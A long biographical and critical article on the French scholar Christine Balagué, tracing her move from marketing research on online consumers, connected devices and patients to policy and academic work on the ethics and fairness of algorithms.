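# Christine Balagué: From Marketing Research to Responsible Digital Technology

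## Education, posts and the record of her career

Christine Balagué is a French management scholar who studies how people use digital technology and, more recently, the ethics and risks of artificial intelligence. She teaches at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, a public school in Évry-Courcouronnes, south of Paris. Her 2026 author page on Risk.net, a news site for financial risk managers, lists her title there as "Professor-HDR of AI and Society". She founded Good in Tech, a research network on responsible digital technology that began as a research chair in 2019.

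She began her career in marketing research. She trained in management and statistics, wrote a doctoral thesis on how consumers behave online, and published books for companies that wanted to sell through the web. How far her research changed direction after that is debatable, and the dates of her degrees, posts and grants provide some initial evidence.

### Degrees and prizes

Most of the dates come from the CV that Balagué posted on HAL, the French open archive for research papers, under the title *Christine Balague*. Its latest entries date from about 2021.

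| Year | Qualification | Institution | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Master in management | ESSEC | The main degree of a business *grande école*, a selective school outside the ordinary university system |
| 1993 | Master in econometrics and statistics | ENSAE | A degree from the *grande école* that trains many of France's official statisticians |
| 2000 | DEA in marketing and strategy | Université Paris-Dauphine | *Diplôme d'études approfondies*, a one-year research degree that students at the time took before a doctorate |
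| 2005 | Doctorate in management | HEC Paris | A PhD from another business *grande école* |
| 2013 | Habilitation (HDR) | Université Paris X Nanterre | The qualification that entitles a scholar to supervise doctoral theses |

France created the habilitation in 1984 to replace an older and longer state doctorate, and it has no close equivalent in Britain or the United States. Candidates, who already hold a PhD, must convince a jury that their work is original and that they can run a research strategy in a broad field and train younger researchers. French universities normally require the habilitation of full professors, so some academics, including Balagué, add the letters HDR to their title.

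Balagué earned her ENSAE degree six years after her ESSEC degree, and her DEA seven years after that. She lists no employer in her CV for any year before her doctorate, and her later biographies do not account for that time either. The earliest research on her HAL page is a 2002 conference paper, presented in Braga, Portugal, on how a retailer can win and keep customers by using panel data on households that switch stores. In 2004 she was a doctoral student at HEC, according to the French national library's record, BnF's *Christine Balagué*.

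The thesis won the HEC Foundation's doctoral thesis prize in 2006 and fourth prize in a competition run by EDAMBA, an association of European doctoral programmes in management. In 2010 Balagué became a *chevalier* (knight) of the Ordre national du Mérite, a state order that ranks below the Légion d'honneur. She does not give the grounds for the award in her CV. She received it three years before her habilitation, when she was better known in Paris for campaigning on internet access than for a senior academic post.

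### Lille and Renaissance Numérique

Her first documented academic post was at the Université des sciences et technologies de Lille, where the BnF record lists her as a *maître de conférences* in 2007. This is the tenured rank below professor in French universities and involves both teaching and research.

An undated profile from the same period, nonfiction.fr's *Christine Balagué*, describes her other work. The site, a book review, listed her among its critics. She belonged to LEM, a laboratory attached to the national research centre CNRS, where she studied the behaviour of internet users and how information spreads through web networks, including viral marketing and "buzz". She taught part-time at HEC, advised several companies on web strategy and served the European Commission as an expert on digital identity. She was also vice-president of the think tank Renaissance Numérique. The profile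 mentions her book *10 ans d'aventure Internet*, published in 2007, so it dates from that year or later. It probably predates September 2009, because by then she was the think tank's co-president.

Academics and heads of internet companies founded Renaissance Numérique in 2005 with the goal that 80% of French people would have a computer and know how to use the internet by 2010. Balagué co-wrote its white paper, *2010: L'Internet pour tous*, which the think tank presented to the 2007 presidential candidates with a press release, *Pour placer Internet au cœur des débats présidentiels* (2007). Only 57% of French households had a computer then and barely more than 40% were online, against almost 70% of British and German households. The paper made fifteen mostly practical proposals, such as having employers give used computers to their staff, selling recycled machines for €99, and letting employees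 trade one day of leave a year for computer training.

As co-president, Balagué made similar arguments. In *Investir dans le numérique*, she and her fellow co-president, Guillaume Buffet, asked the government to spend part of a planned national loan on closing the digital divide (Balagué and Buffet, 2009). They also wanted a €150 million fund to invest in internet companies under what they called ethical rules, including a cap on pay and respect for environmental standards. They estimated that the fund would create 30,000 net jobs by the end of 2012, but did not show the calculation. Later that month, in a press release from Renaissance Numérique (2009), Balagué welcomed European guidelines on high-speed networks and called the neutrality of those networks "a question of freedom and democracy". Network neutrality means that operators carry all content on equal terms.

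She was still co-president on 22 November 2010, when she and Buffet presented Renaissance Numérique's five-year review, *Où va le numérique en France* (2010). By then 68% of French households were online, well above the 2007 level but short of the goal. The think tank considered half of the measures in its white paper to be under way.

In one slide from that press conference, the think tank criticised the state for "repressive" public messaging, citing campaigns about phishing and cybercrime and a "right to be forgotten" charter that in its view stigmatised the privacy risks of social networks. The slides were collective work and prove little about Balagué's own research. Still, the organisation she led in 2010 objected to official warnings about digital risks, and within a decade she was running a research programme on such risks.

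### The move to Télécom École de Management

Sometime between 2007 and 2013, Balagué left Lille for what is now Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, where she still works. Times Higher Education's *Institut Mines-Télécom Business School* describes Institut Mines-Télécom as a public group of twelve engineering schools and one business school. The business school opened in 1979 as INT Management and became Télécom École de Management in 2009. It has about 1,500 students and reports to the Ministry for Economics and Finance, according to Campus France's *Institut Mines-Télécom Business School*. The move gave a marketing scholar with a statistics degree access to the many computer scientists and network engineers at its sister schools, and three of those schools became partners in her first research chair.

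The school took its present name in May 2018, according to a notice on HAL, *TELECOM MANAGEMENT*. Its parent institute, IMT, presented the change as branding in *Télécom Ecole de Management becomes Institut Mines-Télécom Business School*, and stressed the school's mix of management and engineering. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 28 novembre 2023 portant attribution du diplôme de bachelor* (2023) still included "Télécom école de management" in brackets after the new name. Both names refer to the same employer, so the 2018 change did not involve a new job for Balagué.

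It is less clear when she joined the school. In her CV, she dates her professorship from 2014. Her affiliation with the school starts in 2012 in *BALAGUE Christine*, a list of her publications compiled by the French research network Institut Louis Bachelier. IDEAS, an online index of economics papers, links the school to two earlier works: *Facebook, Twitter et les autres* (2010), a book she wrote with David Fayon of the French post office, and *Comment les réseaux sociaux d'entreprises évoluent-ils et participent-ils à la renaissance numérique* (2011), her article on company social networks.

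None of these records is good evidence of employment. The IDEAS entries include the name Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, which did not exist before 2018, so somebody updated the labels long after publication. The Institut Louis Bachelier list also links Balagué to the École des mines de Paris for 2013 to 2015, which her own account of her career does not mention. However, she did found a research chair led by the business school in 2013, so she must have been there by then. Most likely, she joined in a more junior post around 2010 to 2012, passed the habilitation in 2013 and became professor in 2014.

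Balagué lists a thesis she supervised by Florian Paillasson on the spread of information in social networks, defended in December 2013. A French doctorate usually takes at least three years, so Paillasson must have started well before Balagué had the habilitation. In November 2016 she sponsored Margherita Pagani for the same qualification.

### Who paid for the research

A French research chair of this kind is a fixed-term programme led by a named professor, and companies usually cover part of the cost. An American endowed chair, by contrast, pays for a permanent post. The chair money funded Balagué's research, while her salary came with her professorship. When a programme ended, she had to find a new one with a theme that new sponsors would support.

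She founded the first, the Social Networks chair, in 2013. It ran until 2015 with a budget of €900,000. Its partners were Télécom SudParis, Télécom Paris and Télécom Bretagne, three engineering schools of the same institute. The programme covered how information spreads on social networks and the motives and behaviour of their users. She names no corporate sponsor for it.

The second chair, Social Networks and IoT, ran from 2016 to 2019. IoT stands for the internet of things, everyday objects such as watches, scales or kitchen appliances that send and receive data. Its budget was €580,000, about a third less than the first chair's, and this time Balagué names the sponsors. They were Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, which contributed for one year; Groupe SEB, a French manufacturer of household appliances; and Medtronic, which makes medical devices. The research programme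 matched the sponsors' markets by modelling the behaviour of consumers and of patients, who do not appear in the title or description of any earlier chair she held.

Besides her chairs, Balagué lists four collaborative projects that won funding through French state programmes for industrial research and big data and ran at various times between 2013 and 2017. One built a platform for monitoring social networks and managing customer relations. Another, with the carmaker Citroën among the partners, developed a site where companies could collect ideas from the public. Open Food System, a project on food and health led by SEB, had the most partners, bringing together twenty companies and laboratories. Balagué puts the total budget of her research projects at more than €2.5 million.

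SEB therefore led a joint project from 2013 and sponsored a chair from 2016. Between the two, in Google Cloud's interview *Nommer un directeur du numérique ne suffit pas à accomplir une transformation* (2015), Balagué argued that appointing a head of digital is not enough to change a company and that every employee needs training. She singled out SEB as an example of good practice. The interview contains no mention of the joint project. Such ties are common in management research, where companies are at once funders, partners and objects of study, and they are worth remembering when a study of connected devices ends with advice to manufacturers.

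### The council vice-presidency and the current title

The same interview introduced Balagué as vice-president of the National Digital Council (CNNum), the commission that advised the French government on digital policy. Her CV lists this post as 2013 to 2015 in one place and 2013 to 2016 in another. Her Risk.net page and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Christine Balagué* both give 2013 to 2016.

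Official documents support 2016 as the end date. In Aubert (2014), *Question écrite n° 68946*, the member of parliament Julien Aubert questioned the choice of the council's president. The government replied that members served for three years and that the decree appointing them dated from 17 January 2013, so their term ran to January 2016. The interview shows Balagué still in office in October 2015. A press release from the Conseil national du numérique (2016) names the four vice-presidents chosen by a new president, Mounir Mahjoubi, on 22 February 2016, and she is not one of them. "2013–2015" is probably a count of the full calendar years.

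Her present title is recent. In her CV of about 2021 she called herself simply "Professor" and gave two research topics: ethics and responsibility in AI, and the modelling of consumer behaviour in digital and AI environments. The interests listed on her Risk.net page are AI ethics and risks, AI and society, and AI in the information sector, with consumer behaviour no longer among them.

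## Studies of consumers online, from the 2005 thesis to connected devices

Consumer behaviour had been Balagué's main subject since her doctorate. Between 2005 and 2021 she published on people who buy gifts online, keep product blogs, enter innovation contests, wear smartwatches or live with a chronic disease. Before she began studying patients, she wrote mostly for companies that wanted something from their customers, such as purchases, opinions or ideas.

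### Gift lists and viral games

Balagué wrote her thesis, *Multi-agent systems in marketing* (2005), at HEC under Gilles Laurent. In it, she modelled situations in which many people act at once and affect one another. One case was the online gift list, where people post the presents they would like and their friends visit the site to buy them. The other was a viral marketing game, an online promotional quiz whose players recruit more players.

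She used the Petri net, a kind of diagram named after the German computer scientist Carl Adam Petri, who analysed it in his 1962 dissertation. Circles called places stand for states, such as "has received the email". Dots called tokens sit in the places, and each can stand for one person. Bars called transitions stand for events, such as "opens the email". Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places, and each arrow has a weight, usually 1.

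A transition can fire only when every place with an arrow to that transition holds enough tokens. Firing removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to the places the transition points to. Let M(p) be the number of tokens in place p, W(p,t) the weight of the arrow from p to transition t, and W(t,p) the weight of the arrow from t to p. The weight is zero where there is no arrow. Then t can fire if M(p) ≥ W(p,t) for every place p, and the new number of tokens in each place is M(p) − W(p,t) + W(t,p).

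This rule suits a gift list because a purchase needs both a present still on the list and a friend on the site. Suppose one place holds a token for each present and another holds a token for each friend. The transition "buy" takes one token from each place, so two friends cannot buy the same present.

A marketer could use such a model to simulate an email campaign. In an invented example, a company emails 1,000 people, so 1,000 tokens start in the place "received". If 30% of them open the message, the transition "open" fires 300 times. If 10% of those 300 people invite two friends each, the transition "invite" fires 30 times. The arrow out of "invite" has a weight of 2, so the first round brings in 60 recruits. The marketer can then change one rate at a time and compare the results.

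| Invented campaign | Open the email | Openers who invite two friends | Recruits in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 10% | 60 |
| Better subject line | 40% | 10% | 80 |
| Reward for inviting friends | 30% | 20% | 120 |

In the original campaign, each email yields 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.06 recruits. If the recruits behave like the first recipients, the second round adds fewer than four people and the campaign ends with about 64 recruits. It would keep growing only if each person brought in more than one other on average, which at these rates would require those who invited friends to invite more than 33 each.

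Simple multiplication is enough for a case like this, but Petri nets become more useful when chance and timing matter. In *Web users networks modeling by Stochastic Petri Net* (2005), Balagué used a version in which each transition fires after a random delay. A computer can run such a model many times and record how much the results vary. In the invented example, if people decide independently, the campaign with the better subject line still brings in fewer recruits than the original about one time in ten.

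She and Janghyuk Lee had already tried the method on gift lists. *Dynamic modeling of web purchase behavior and e-mailing impact by Petri net* (Balagué and Lee, 2004) described visits and purchases with probability distributions and linked them in sequence. Its basic model performed better than negative binomial regression, a standard way to predict counts such as visits per customer. The regression allows for large differences between customers but ignores the order of events. Balagué and Lee then added the interval between emails to their model to measure its effect on visits and purchases.

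For the viral game, Balagué (2005), in *Mesure de la performance et optimisation d'opération de marketing viral on line*, looked for the number and position of "viral questions" that would spread the game furthest. These questions presumably asked players to invite friends. Their position matters because players drop out. If a game loses 10% of its remaining players at each question (again an invented figure), a request after the first question reaches 90% of those who started, and a request after the tenth reaches only 35%. The later request brings in more people only if the remaining players are over two and a half times as willing to invite someone.

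Balagué found her best settings by simulation. Simulation is inexpensive and lets a company try strategies it would not risk on real customers, but the results are only as good as the rates in the model. If people tire of invitations from friends, for example, a game that did well in simulation could still fail. The comparison with negative binomial regression is better evidence for the method, although it covers only one rival technique and one kind of site. She and her former supervisor returned to the subject in an HEC research report, Laurent and Balagué (2013), *Managing viral marketing games*.

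Petri nets also took up much of her 2013 habilitation, which Institut Louis Bachelier lists as a report on internet users' behaviour "from websites to social networks". The first of its three parts covered customer satisfaction, paying people who take part in online studies, and their reactions to being asked to identify themselves online. The second set out the models of email campaigns and viral games. The third covered how information spreads on social networks, how to measure it and how companies can manage customer relations there, with the stated aim of developing effective marketing strategies. In 2017, Balagué gave a talk on predictive marketing as an ethical problem.

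She also wrote for business readers. The BnF record, *Christine Balagué*, lists *10 ans d'aventure Internet* (2007) and *Les succès du web à la française* (2012), which presented companies such as Deezer and PriceMinister as models. The best known of these books is probably *Facebook, Twitter et les autres* (2010), a guide written with David Fayon that went into further editions. It taught companies how to use social networks to promote a brand, recruit staff, find partners and "generate buzz".

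### What consumers write on blogs

Companies that test a new product often ask consumers to write about it online. Balagué and de Valck (2013), in *Using Blogs to Solicit Consumer Feedback*, ran a field experiment on how to set up the blogs. Kristine de Valck was a marketing researcher at HEC. They varied two things:

- Questioning: the company either put specific questions to the participants or let them write what they liked.
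- Interaction: participants either blogged individually or took part in a collective blog.

People who blogged individually, without being asked questions, gave the best feedback. This design also held up well over time and gave the company more insight into participants' backgrounds and how they experienced the product. But a collective blog with directive questions produced the most feedback.

This is probably because the features that make people write more also narrow what they write about. A question nearly always gets an answer, but it also directs participants to what the company already had in mind. Other people's posts give participants something to respond to, but participants may end up repeating what they read. A company should therefore ask questions when it needs many comments on a known problem, but do without them when it wants to discover an unexpected problem with a product,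 even though directive questioning was the industry standard.

Because the researchers set the conditions, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing company blogs. But its setting was narrow. Balagué and de Valck's earlier version, *Home users blogs to test products*, was about people who tried products at home, and librarians catalogued the 2013 article under France, the food industry and "functional food", meaning food with added health benefits. People can probably say a good deal about a food without prompting, but they may have less to say about an insurance policy. "Quality" is also harder to measure than quantity, because someone must judge which comments are useful.

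Food remained a theme in Balagué's work on social networks, which overlapped with the Open Food System project. In 2014 she and Damien Renard analysed 854 cooking blogs with 61,388 posts. They used an algorithm that gives each blog a "hub" score, which is high if it links to many authoritative blogs, and an "authority" score, which is high if many good hubs link to it. The influential bloggers were the most popular on social networks, though they published less than others.

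With Lamya Benamar and Mohamad Ghassany, she then studied a consumer-run community on social media devoted to a product. They read and classified members' posts to work out what social roles people played. The roles differed, for example, in whether members mostly asked for information or shared it, and in whether they wrote factually or emotionally. According to the abstracts collected by Institut Louis Bachelier, there were eight roles in one 2016 conference paper, nine in another and ten in the 2017 journal article. The changing count suggests that the boundaries between roles were partly a matter of judgement, though researchers often refine their categories.

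### Competition and cooperation among 177 students

Companies also ask the public for ideas, usually through a contest. Some sites encourage participants to work together instead. On others, participants cooperate and compete at the same time, which management scholars call coopetition. A participant might comment on a rival's idea and help improve it while still hoping to win.

In *What affects creative performance in idea co-creation* (2016), Balagué, Zhenzhen Zhao, Damien Renard and Mehdi Elmoukhliss compared the competitive, cooperative and coopetitive models by having 177 students generate ideas for an established company. The coopetitive group came up with more ideas than the other two, and more creative ones. In a conference paper that year, the team also reported that coopetition led to more positive attitudes towards the organisation.

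In the blog experiment, by contrast, no single design was best for both quantity and quality. But the tasks were different. The bloggers were reporting on their own experience, and other people's comments could easily interfere with that. In a contest for ideas, participants can build on what others propose.

The finding may not hold on a commercial platform. Students in a study have not chosen the contest out of interest in the product or the prize. They may also know each other, which would make cooperation easier. On a real site, people can leave whenever they like, and a participant who shares a good idea may see a stranger win with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contest rules can affect creativity, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a company.

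In a 2017 article in *Revue Française de Gestion*, the team also examined sixty real sites that collect ideas from the public and found that most had some form of coopetition, either mild or marked. A survey like this cannot show whether coopetition improved the sites' results.

Another study, published in *Decision Support Systems* in 2018, was about how participants rate each other's ideas. The researchers mapped the interactions between users of a contest site and calculated how central each user was in the network. Users with more contacts or a higher authority score tended to receive more positive ratings. This may be because people vote for those they know, and the researchers proposed using network scores to correct for this bias. But people with good ideas may also attract more contacts, in which case the correction would penalise them. Balagué's later work on fairness in recommender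 systems again raised the concern that a ranking may reward something other than merit.

In 2017 Balagué returned to the approach of her thesis, simulating a contest platform with Elmoukhliss and Amine Louati. The simulated agents were cooperators, competitors or "coopetitors", and each decided whom to deal with based on trust built up in earlier interactions. The team varied the mix of agents to see how this affected the platform's performance. As with the viral game, the simulation could suggest how to design a platform, but it could not confirm that real participants would behave like the agents. According to her CV, *Christine Balague*, Elmoukhliss defended his doctoral thesis on coopetition, which she supervised, in June 2018.

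### How people come to use connected devices

By 2018, Balagué had turned to connected devices through her second research chair. That year, in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, she wrote that most connected watches, bracelets and glasses were gadgets that people bought on a whim and soon forgot in a drawer, while medical devices such as glucose meters had become indispensable to patients. She wanted to know why people kept using some devices and abandoned others.

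Her answer centred on appropriation, the process by which a person makes a device part of daily life after acquiring it. The owner of a smartwatch, for example, has to learn what it does, adjust it and come to feel that it is theirs. Balagué studied this mainly with her doctoral student Zeling Zhong. In 2019 they presented a survey of 505 users of connected devices, and the Institut Louis Bachelier list includes the abstracts.

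Zhong and Balagué treated appropriation as a composite of six components: knowledge, consciousness, self-adaptation, control, creation and psychological ownership. A person can therefore be high on one and low on another. They estimated each component from several survey answers, then used structural equation modelling, a statistical technique, to estimate how appropriation related to people's needs and attitudes.

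Appropriation was higher among people with a stronger need to express their identity, have a place of their own and feel effective. Those who appropriated their device more also valued it more and were more satisfied with life. They also took part in more "extra-role" activities, which go beyond ordinary use of the product, such as helping other customers. These activities accounted for part of the link between appropriation and the value people saw in the device.

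The survey cannot establish whether appropriation or life satisfaction came first. Zhong and Balagué wrote of the "positive impact" of appropriation on life satisfaction, but people who are already content may simply be more willing to experiment with a new watch. All the answers were also self-reported, and people who tend to give high ratings will rate both their device and their lives highly, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other. Because the respondents were users, the survey probably missed many people who had stopped using their device, and they had the most to say about why appropriation fails.

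Interviews are better suited to showing how a habit develops. Benamar, Balagué and Zhong (2020) interviewed smartwatch owners for *Internet of Things devices appropriation process* and identified four stages: symbolic appropriation, exploration, use construction and stabilisation. Owners valued different things about the watch, and interacted with it differently, at each stage. The interviews do not show what proportion of buyers make the watch part of their routine, which would require following a large group from the day of purchase.

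Both the interviews and a classification of devices that Zhong and Balagué published in 2021 led to advice for companies. Huawei and SEB, which helped to pay for the chair, had an interest in keeping customers attached to their products. That interest may help to explain why the researchers treated abandoned devices mainly as a problem to overcome, although leaving a watch in a drawer may be a sensible decision for some owners. The funding is no reason to reject the findings, and Balagué's comments about gadgets were unflattering to the industry.

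### Patients with chronic disease

The same chair, whose sponsors included Medtronic, also studied patients. Camille Vansimaeys, Benamar and Balagué surveyed 954 people with chronic diseases about their use of the internet, mobile apps and connected devices, and published the results as *Digital health and management of chronic disease* (2021). They grouped the respondents using k-means clustering, in which researchers choose the number of groups and an algorithm assigns each person to the group whose average answers are closest to their own, recalculating the averages until the groups stop changing.

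| Profile | Share of respondents | Approximate number | Use of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperconnected | 8.9% | 85 | Regular use of the internet, apps and connected devices |
| Biconnected | 19.1% | 182 | Regular use of the internet and apps |
| Hypoconnected | 72% | 687 | Casual use of the internet only |

Nearly three quarters of these patients therefore made little use of digital health technology. The true proportion may well be higher, because the questionnaire was online and people who rarely use the internet were less likely to see it. The three profiles are best read as a convenient summary of the sample, because k-means always produces the number of groups researchers request, even when there are no sharp divisions between people.

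Patients in the two more connected groups felt more empowered, knew more about their treatment and were more committed to their doctors. This goes against the fear that patients who look things up online will turn away from their doctors. But the groups did not differ in how often patients failed to follow their treatment, arguably the most important of these measures for health. They also did not differ in patients' motivation to look after their health, their confidence that they could manage it or their trust in their doctor.

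The authors concluded that digital technologies seem to give patients information that empowers them and improves their relationship with their doctor. In a 2019 conference abstract on the same survey, they went further, writing that the technologies "effectively transform patients toward empowerment". A survey at a single point in time cannot support that claim, because patients who already take charge of their illness are probably more likely to download an app, and a doctor they get on well with may have recommended it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give an app to some patients at random and compare them with the rest, or at least survey the same people several times.

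Balagué continued this research until at least 2021, alongside her work on ethics. That year, she and Vansimaeys presented plans for analysing a survey of 213 women with endometriosis, a painful condition that often takes years to diagnose, to find out whether digital tools helped them and at what stage of their care. With other colleagues, they also interviewed 14 doctors, nurses, dieticians and psychologists about a mobile app for teenagers with type 1 diabetes. Balagué's earlier studies had mostly addressed the concerns of companies selling products, but these health professionals were concerned with their relationship with patients. They thought the app could strengthen it, but also saw a risk that digital tools could harm it. The researchers related these findings to the wider worry that technology might dehumanise care.

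## Public policy and the first writings on the ethics of algorithms, 2013–2018

Balagué had been writing for several years about the harm digital tools can do before she studied the diabetes app. The first text about the ethics of algorithms on her publication list dates from 2016, when she had just finished three years as a vice-president of the National Digital Council. Two of the three remedies she proposed in it had appeared in a 2015 Council report.

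### The Council and its reports

The Council was an independent advisory commission. Ministers could ask for its opinion on a policy or draft law, and it could also choose its own subjects. The government did not have to follow its advice. Its secretary-general, Bonnet (2017), writes in *Transformation numérique* that its thirty members were unpaid, served in a personal capacity and included researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and activists.

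CNNum's *Rapport d’activité 2014-2015* lists Balagué as vice-president for freedoms and fundamental rights. Her fellow members ranged from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler and the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul to Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, the founder of Criteo, which sells targeted online advertising. The Council produced its reports collectively, and there is more evidence of her personal part in some than in others.

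| Subject | Date | Balagué's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | 2013 | Vice-president of the Council |
| Digital inclusion | November 2013 | Vice-president; the report is on her publication list |
| Platform neutrality | May 2014 | Vice-president |
| Education | October 2014 | Named member of the thirteen-person working group |
| Health | 2014–2015 | Vice-president; gave talks on the subject in 2016 |
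| Work and employment | January 2016 | Vice-president of the working group; discussed the subject with members of parliament that March |

The education report, *Jules Ferry 3.0*, is the easiest to match to Balagué's own views. It is named after the nineteenth-century minister who made French primary schooling free and compulsory. The working group wanted specially qualified teachers to teach computer science in schools, and proposed a new baccalauréat in "digital humanities" and 500 new doctoral theses a year on how digital technology changes learning. In her October 2015 interview with Google Cloud, Balagué likewise argued that large-scale change would come only when schools taught computational thinking and learning by trial and error.

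The platform report matters more for her later work, but there is less to connect it to her personally. Platforms are services such as search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, through which people reach information, goods or each other. The Council made four main demands:

- Make people's existing rights effective on platforms.
- Ensure fair dealing in the collection and use of data.
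- Invest heavily in skills and knowledge, to balance relations between platforms, their business partners and their users.
- Create the conditions for alternatives and new entrants.

These demands were at least as much about market power as about algorithms. The Council feared that a few very large companies would stifle creation and free exchange on the internet. It was also wary of the state, and in July 2014 it opposed a plan to let officials block websites that promoted terrorism, arguing that the blocking would not work and that judges would have too small a role. This opinion was the closest to Balagué's portfolio, and it fits the position she had taken on network neutrality in 2009.

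In her own articles, however, she still wrote mostly about what companies could gain. In 2015, according to the list compiled by Institut Louis Bachelier, she published one piece on the "opportunities" of big data and another on social networks as "an opportunity for companies". She described how the largest platforms offer a free service and collect masses of data to sell advertising, but she was writing for market researchers, who could use such data themselves.

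### Four risks and three remedies

In June 2015, after a national consultation that drew 17,678 online contributions, CNNum published its broadest report, *Ambition numérique* (2015). In the preface, the Council's president, Benoît Thieulin, called for platforms to meet requirements of *loyauté*, usually translated as loyalty or fairness. Here it is close to fair dealing, meaning that a service should do what it leads its users to expect. Thieulin also proposed a European agency to rate platforms on it. An extract in the press pack, *Remise du rapport ambition numérique* (2015), made clear that he wanted the principle in law. That November, CNNum drew on the report in its opinion on the government's bill, *Avis n°2015-3 relatif au projet de loi pour une République numérique* (2015).

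In *Advocating for the fairness of algorithms* (2016), a paper for a conference volume on the governance of algorithms, Balagué took up the same principle under her own name and identified four risks.

One concern was that profiling could bring back illegal discrimination. A company can discriminate against a group without knowing who belongs to it, by combining other data that point to the same people. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from two districts, and a minority makes up 80% of applicants in one and 20% in the other. If its software rejects everyone from the first district, it turns down 80% of minority applicants and 20% of the others, without any record of who belongs to the minority.

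She also worried that personalisation could confine people to their existing tastes and opinions. When a service uses past clicks to choose what to show, it receives more clicks of the same kind, which then shape the next selection. Balagué considered this a threat to personal development and cultural pluralism. This effect is harder to establish than discrimination, since people also choose like-minded friends and newspapers without software.

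Her third concern was excessive trust. Recommendations based on false or approximate assumptions may steer people without their realising it. The last was "solutionism", the habit of answering social problems with software when they need another kind of intervention. Her slides *L’éthique des algorithmes en santé* (Balagué, 2017) later gave the example of the French university admissions system Admission Post-Bac (APB). The state had introduced APB to make admissions more efficient and less opaque, but applicants could not tell how much their grades counted. Popular courses with too many candidates selected them at random, and a better algorithm could have changed who got in but not the number of places.

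Her remedies were a legal duty of *loyauté*, rating agencies, and a body of expert auditors, or "algorithmists", whom a regulator could call on. The first two were already in the Council's report, and all three would be hard to put into practice.

A legal duty needs a definition that a court can apply. If fair dealing (*loyauté*) means only that a company must be honest about how its service works, it does not cover all four risks. The lender in the example could announce that it rejects applicants from one district, and it would still be discriminating. Algorithmic fairness is a different aim, that an algorithm should not treat people or groups unjustly. France included the *loyauté* of platforms in its Digital Republic law of October 2016, but that left unjust treatment by algorithms to discrimination law.

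Thieulin expected the rating agency to influence platforms through their reputations and investors' decisions, but the Council had proposed it before anyone had an agreed way to measure what it would rate. In December 2016, eighteen months after the proposal, the Council was asked to design a method for assessing platforms and to try it out in public. CNNum's *8 sujets au cœur des réflexions* (2017) explains that the request came because researchers, civil society groups and several regulators had found too little objective evidence about what platforms did.

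Auditors would need the legal power to inspect private systems and enough skill to understand them. In her 2017 slides, Balagué explained that reading the code is not enough, because many people may have written it, it changes constantly, and its results vary with the user's location and situation. An audit therefore shows only how the system behaves at one moment. She suggested combining several methods, including interviews with the designers and reverse engineering, in which investigators vary the inputs and study how the outputs change. This would be slow and expensive, and a regulator could probably examine only a few systems this way.

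### The 2017 articles and talks

In 2017 Balagué made the argument to managers in the French edition of *Harvard Business Review*, writing that companies dependent on data could not avoid asking whether their algorithms were responsible. The same year, she spoke at a study day on algorithms as decision-makers, using predictive marketing, a subject close to her early research, as her example. A company can use a model that predicts which customers will answer an email to decide whom to leave out. Leaving people out becomes an ethical issue when the email contains a job offer or a cheaper loan.

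Her best documented article of the year is *L'éthique, grande oubliée des algorithmes*, from I'MTech, her institute's science news site. The bibliographic record credits her as its author, but the article quotes her in the third person, so only the quotations are certain to be her words. An English version survives in UP' Magazine as *Ethics, the great oblivion of algorithms*. In it, Balagué said that people had become aware of the collection of personal data but much less so of what algorithms then did with it. She blamed developers' priorities more than bad intentions, saying that data scientists try to optimise their algorithms and do not necessarily think about the ethics of the resulting choices.

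The evidence in the article is uneven. It cites experiments by the psychologist Robert Epstein, who found that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of at least 20% of undecided voters. These experiments show what a company could do by favouring a candidate in its search results, but not that any company has done so. The article also cites Facebook's 2012 experiment on about 700,000 users and reports that those who saw negative posts then wrote mostly negative ones. This seriously exaggerates the published effect, which was a change of about a tenth of a percentage point in the share of emotional words people used.

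In a third example, Grazia Cecere, an economist at Balagué's school, placed an advert about science and technology on a large social network. The network showed it mainly to men, even though women were more interested. She attributed this to stereotypes that the algorithm had learned. Price could also explain it. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, software that selects the cheapest views will show the advert to more men, whatever its developers believe. A researcher would need data on prices as well as on who saw the advert to tell the two explanations apart.

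Balagué was also on the scientific board of TransAlgo, a platform led by the computer science institute Inria to measure how transparent algorithms are. It would look at the data algorithms used and produced, and at how open their code was. But she did not think disclosure was enough. She pointed out that Twitter had just begun to show users the interests it assigned to them, but did not explain how it chose those interests.

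### Cerna and the slides on health

From 2015 to 2018 Balagué belonged to Cerna, the committee on the ethics of digital research set up by Allistène, the alliance of French computing research bodies. Her slide about Cerna's report on machine learning credits eight people, including Abiteboul, her colleague on the Council, but not Balagué. The recommendations she presented from the report are therefore better read as the committee's than as her own.

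She presented them in Toulouse on 22 June 2017, at a workshop on algorithms in health. The workshop was part of a debate on the ethics of digital technology that France's data protection authority, CNIL, organised under the Digital Republic law. CNIL opened the debate in January with the event described in its *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017). Only 22 people took part in the workshop, all from the public sector, according to Genotoul Societal's *Ethique des algorithmes, enjeux pour la santé* (2017). None of them wanted algorithms to replace human decisions about treatment.

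At the workshop, Balagué highlighted one recommendation, which she described as new. Cerna held trainers, as well as designers, responsible for bias in a learning system's data, because the system depends on the examples it receives. Cerna admitted that the tools for detecting such bias had yet to be developed. It also advised trainers not to store socially sensitive variables such as ethnicity, sex or age, or allow a program to reconstruct them. This may protect people from direct discrimination, but it makes indirect discrimination harder to find, because an auditor can't check whether a system treats women worse than men without knowing which patients are women.

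In the most original part of the slides, on value judgements, Balagué relied on a 2011 paper by Felicitas Kraemer, Kees van Overveld and Martin Peterson. Software that looks for disease in medical images can flag a healthy person (a false positive) or miss a sick one (a false negative), and its designers usually have to accept more of one error to get fewer of the other.

In an invented set of 1,000 scans, ten show cancer. A lenient setting finds nine of the cancers and wrongly flags 90 healthy people, while a strict one finds seven and wrongly flags 20. The lenient setting finds two more cancers but raises 70 more false alarms, or 35 for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, which data about the scans cannot settle. Balagué argued that doctors tend to prefer false positives, while scientists tend to prefer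 false negatives because later work may build on a false finding.

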